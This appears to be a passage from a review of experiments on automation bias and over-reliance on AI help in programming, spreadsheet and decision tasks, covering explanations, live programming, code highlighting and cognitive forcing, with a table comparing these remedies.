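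Writing first did not prevent omission errors. In both groups with AI, students struggled to find mistakes that GPT-4's hint had left out. Most of these mistakes were hard to spot, but one program rounded its result to five decimal places although the assignment said not to round, and most students with AI missed that too. One student removed a correct point from the original hint, possibly because GPT-4 had not mentioned it. There is no comparable figure for students who worked alone, so it isn't clear how many of these mistakes students would have missed without AI.

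Singh and colleagues warned all students with AI help that GPT-4's hints could be wrong or incomplete. About 39% of those who wrote their hint first later made changes that damaged it in some way, such as giving away the whole solution, though some of them also improved it in other ways.

The differences in test scores were not significant. Thirty-five students did not take the test, some because a mistake in the syllabus made it look optional, and the comparison covers only 55.

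### When do explanations help?

Explanations can make wrong answers more convincing, as well as right ones. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether explanations improve decisions when people already see how confident the AI is. About 100 people in each condition judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. For the reviews, the explanations highlighted words that supported the AI's answer. For the logic questions, they gave a short argument for it.

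On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI was right 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88%. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong, so they did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong.

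The book reviews were an exception, where explanations improved performance by about 5% when the AI was wrong. The researchers suggest that most people could see these errors for themselves and learned to rely on the AI less.

Bansal and colleagues also tried showing people the evidence for both possible answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often, but they still had to work out the right answer, and their final accuracy did not improve.

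Explanations worked better in maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, with 731 participants in total. The AI suggested one of four exits, and its explanation was a route drawn on the maze, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong. In the largest mazes, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the suggested exit, and they were more accurate overall. In the small and medium mazes, the route made no clear difference.

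Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this by comparing the effort of checking the explanation with the effort of solving the task. Following a line through a large maze is much easier than finding the way out, so the drawing made checking worthwhile. In a small maze, people could easily find the exit themselves. A list of directions such as "left, up, right" did not help even in the large mazes, because following it took too much effort. In the most extreme version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer.

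By the same reasoning, an explanation of code should contain something easier to check than the code. For the function that counts passing marks, that could be a run with the marks 40 and 60, which exposes the mistake at once. The maze drawings always revealed the AI's errors, but a language model could easily choose an example that hides the fault.

*Explaining Software Fault Predictions to Spreadsheet Users* (Mukhtar, Hofer and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations by asking 120 people to describe what was wrong with three spreadsheet cells that SmellChecker had highlighted. The experiment measured people's understanding and stated trust, not whether they accepted wrong advice. All three cells were faulty, and the spreadsheet had no other faults.

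| Explanation | Average understanding, out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Only a score for how suspicious the formula was | 1.40 |
| A bar chart of the measurements that contributed most to the score | 1.12 |
| Sentences describing those measurements | 1.58 |
| A sentence by the researchers that named the fault | 1.83 |

People who read the descriptive sentences did not understand any of the three faults significantly better than people who saw only the score. People who saw the chart understood the faults least, yet trusted the tool as much as those who read the sentences. People who saw only the score reported the least trust. An explanation can evidently make people trust a tool more without helping them understand its findings.

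Greater trust could not do harm in this experiment because the tool made no errors. If a tool raised false alarms, greater trust might lead someone to "repair" a correct formula, a risk that Mukhtar and colleagues mention.

### Making checks cheaper

Live programming shows what a program is doing while someone edits it. Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, tested whether it helps people judge an assistant's code. They gave 17 people, mostly students, a Python editor and two tasks, each with five prepared AI suggestions and a ten-minute limit. For eight participants, the editor displayed the values of variables beside each line and updated them after every change. The other nine had to run the code and print the values themselves.

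One task was to find the most common pair of neighbouring letters in a text, choosing the alphabetically first pair if there was a tie. None of the suggestions handled ties correctly. Three people without live values unknowingly submitted wrong code. One of them never ran the code, and another relied on an incorrect comment that the code settled ties alphabetically. Nobody with live values made this mistake, and five of the eight discovered the problem when they saw two pairs with the same count.

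The other task was to calculate statistics from a table about dogs, and two of the five suggestions were right. Three people without live values ran out of time before working out which suggestions to trust, while everyone with live values managed to judge them. The researchers count the three timeouts as under-reliance, though running out of time isn't quite the same as rejecting a right answer.

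On each task, three of the nine people without live values failed and none of the eight with them did, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.206). Across the tasks, five of the nine failed at least once, compared with none of the eight. A difference this large would be unlikely to occur by chance (p = 0.03), but this count combines two kinds of failure and was not part of the planned analysis. The result is promising but needs to be tested in a larger experiment.

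Live values require a program complete enough to run and someone to choose the inputs. On the dog task, people with live values spent 14% of their time in the panel that listed the suggestions, compared with 30% for the others, so they probably read less of the code. Reading less saves time if the values reveal the fault, but the fault in the letter task would have stayed hidden if the text had contained no tie.

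Spreadsheets have always shown their values live, and users still overlook many faults in them. A displayed value helps users find a fault only if they can tell that the value is wrong.

Ferdowsi and colleagues suggest that an AI could also generate the test inputs. A generated test may repeat the program's mistake, as EvoSuite's tests did, so the user still has to confirm the expected result. But answering a question such as "Should a mark of 50 count as a pass?" may be easier than finding the same fault by reading a loop.

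An auditing tool for AI-generated spreadsheets could group formulas that follow the same pattern. The project cost spreadsheet had 50 formulas but only 12 distinct ones, so a user could check one formula from each group instead of all 50. The tool would have to group formulas reliably, because the user could miss a fault in an unchecked formula that was in the wrong group.

### Highlighting doubtful code

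A display can direct people to the code that most needs attention. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos and other researchers tested this with 30 programmers, comparing plain suggestions with two kinds of highlighting. Marking the code that the language model had been least likely to generate brought no benefit, but marking the code that programmers would most probably need to edit led to faster work and more targeted edits.

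A model's uncertainty about a piece of code doesn't measure the chance of a fault there. The model might assign similar probabilities to two equally good names for a variable, but a high probability to ">" where the program needs ">=". A prediction of what programmers will edit comes closer to what the user needs to know.

Faster work and better-aimed edits don't prove that people accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Highlighting could also cause omission errors, as the spreadsheet checker did, if programmers assume that unmarked code is correct.

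The experiments by Bansal and colleagues also don't show whether a confidence percentage helps, because no group received the AI's advice without seeing its confidence.

### Do the effects last?

Most of these experiments lasted a single session, so they can't show whether people get used to a warning or find ways around a forced delay. The hint-writing experiment covered two weeks. In the group that wrote their own hints before seeing GPT-4's, the median time fell from about 28 minutes to 13, and the number of students who read GPT-4's hint and left their own unchanged rose from one to four. The students may have become quicker with practice or put in less effort.

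Ordinary assistance may increase over-trust over time. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, a commentary published by Tech Policy Press, describes research in which systems that gave direct answers were associated with growing reliance. When these systems later gave wrong guidance, people were less able to detect even obvious errors. The commentary gives no figures, but the pattern resembles the "learned carelessness" that Parasuraman and Manzey describe. A countermeasure that works in the first hour may therefore have more over-trust to counteract after several months.

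### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Evidence | Size of effect | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning that users must acknowledge | Mukhtar and colleagues (2021): 59 people, spreadsheet | 2.2 more faults found, out of nine | Three more correct formulas marked as faulty, and over four more minutes |
| Training about automation bias | Skitka: 144 students, flight simulation | Wrong directions followed fell from 3.84 to 2.59 of six | No effect on omission errors; effect on right advice not measured |
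| Accountability | Mosier and colleagues: professional pilots, simulated flights | No significant effect, though students in other experiments improved | Someone has to review people's work |
| Bonus for each right answer | Vasconcelos and colleagues: 114 people, mazes | Less over-reliance at 50 cents than at 1 cent | The bonus itself, and a way to identify right answers |
| Cognitive forcing | Buçinca and colleagues: 199 people, meals | Over-reliance fell from 64% to 48% | Accuracy about five points lower when the AI was right |
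| Guided work with generated code | Kazemitabaar and colleagues: 42 students, programming | No significant gain in learning; over-reliance not measured | 1.8 to 2.7 times as long |
| Own attempt before the AI's | Singh and colleagues: 97 students, hints for faulty programs | No significant advantage over AI help on request | 16 more minutes in the first week, two in the second |
| Explanations that support the AI's answer | Bansal and colleagues: about 100 people per condition, reviews and logic questions | No significant gain in accuracy | More agreement with wrong answers on two of three tasks |
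| Explanations that are easy to check | Vasconcelos and colleagues: 340 people, mazes | Less over-reliance in the largest mazes only | The explanation must reveal the AI's errors |
| Explanations of spreadsheet faults | Mukhtar and colleagues (2023): 120 people, spreadsheet | Over-reliance not measured | Can raise trust without improving understanding |
| Live display of values | Ferdowsi and colleagues: 17 people, programming | Nobody accepted wrong code, compared with three of nine (not significant) | Needs a program that runs and suitable inputs |
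| Highlighting code likely to need editing | *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*: 30 programmers | Faster work and more targeted edits | Unmarked code may look safe |
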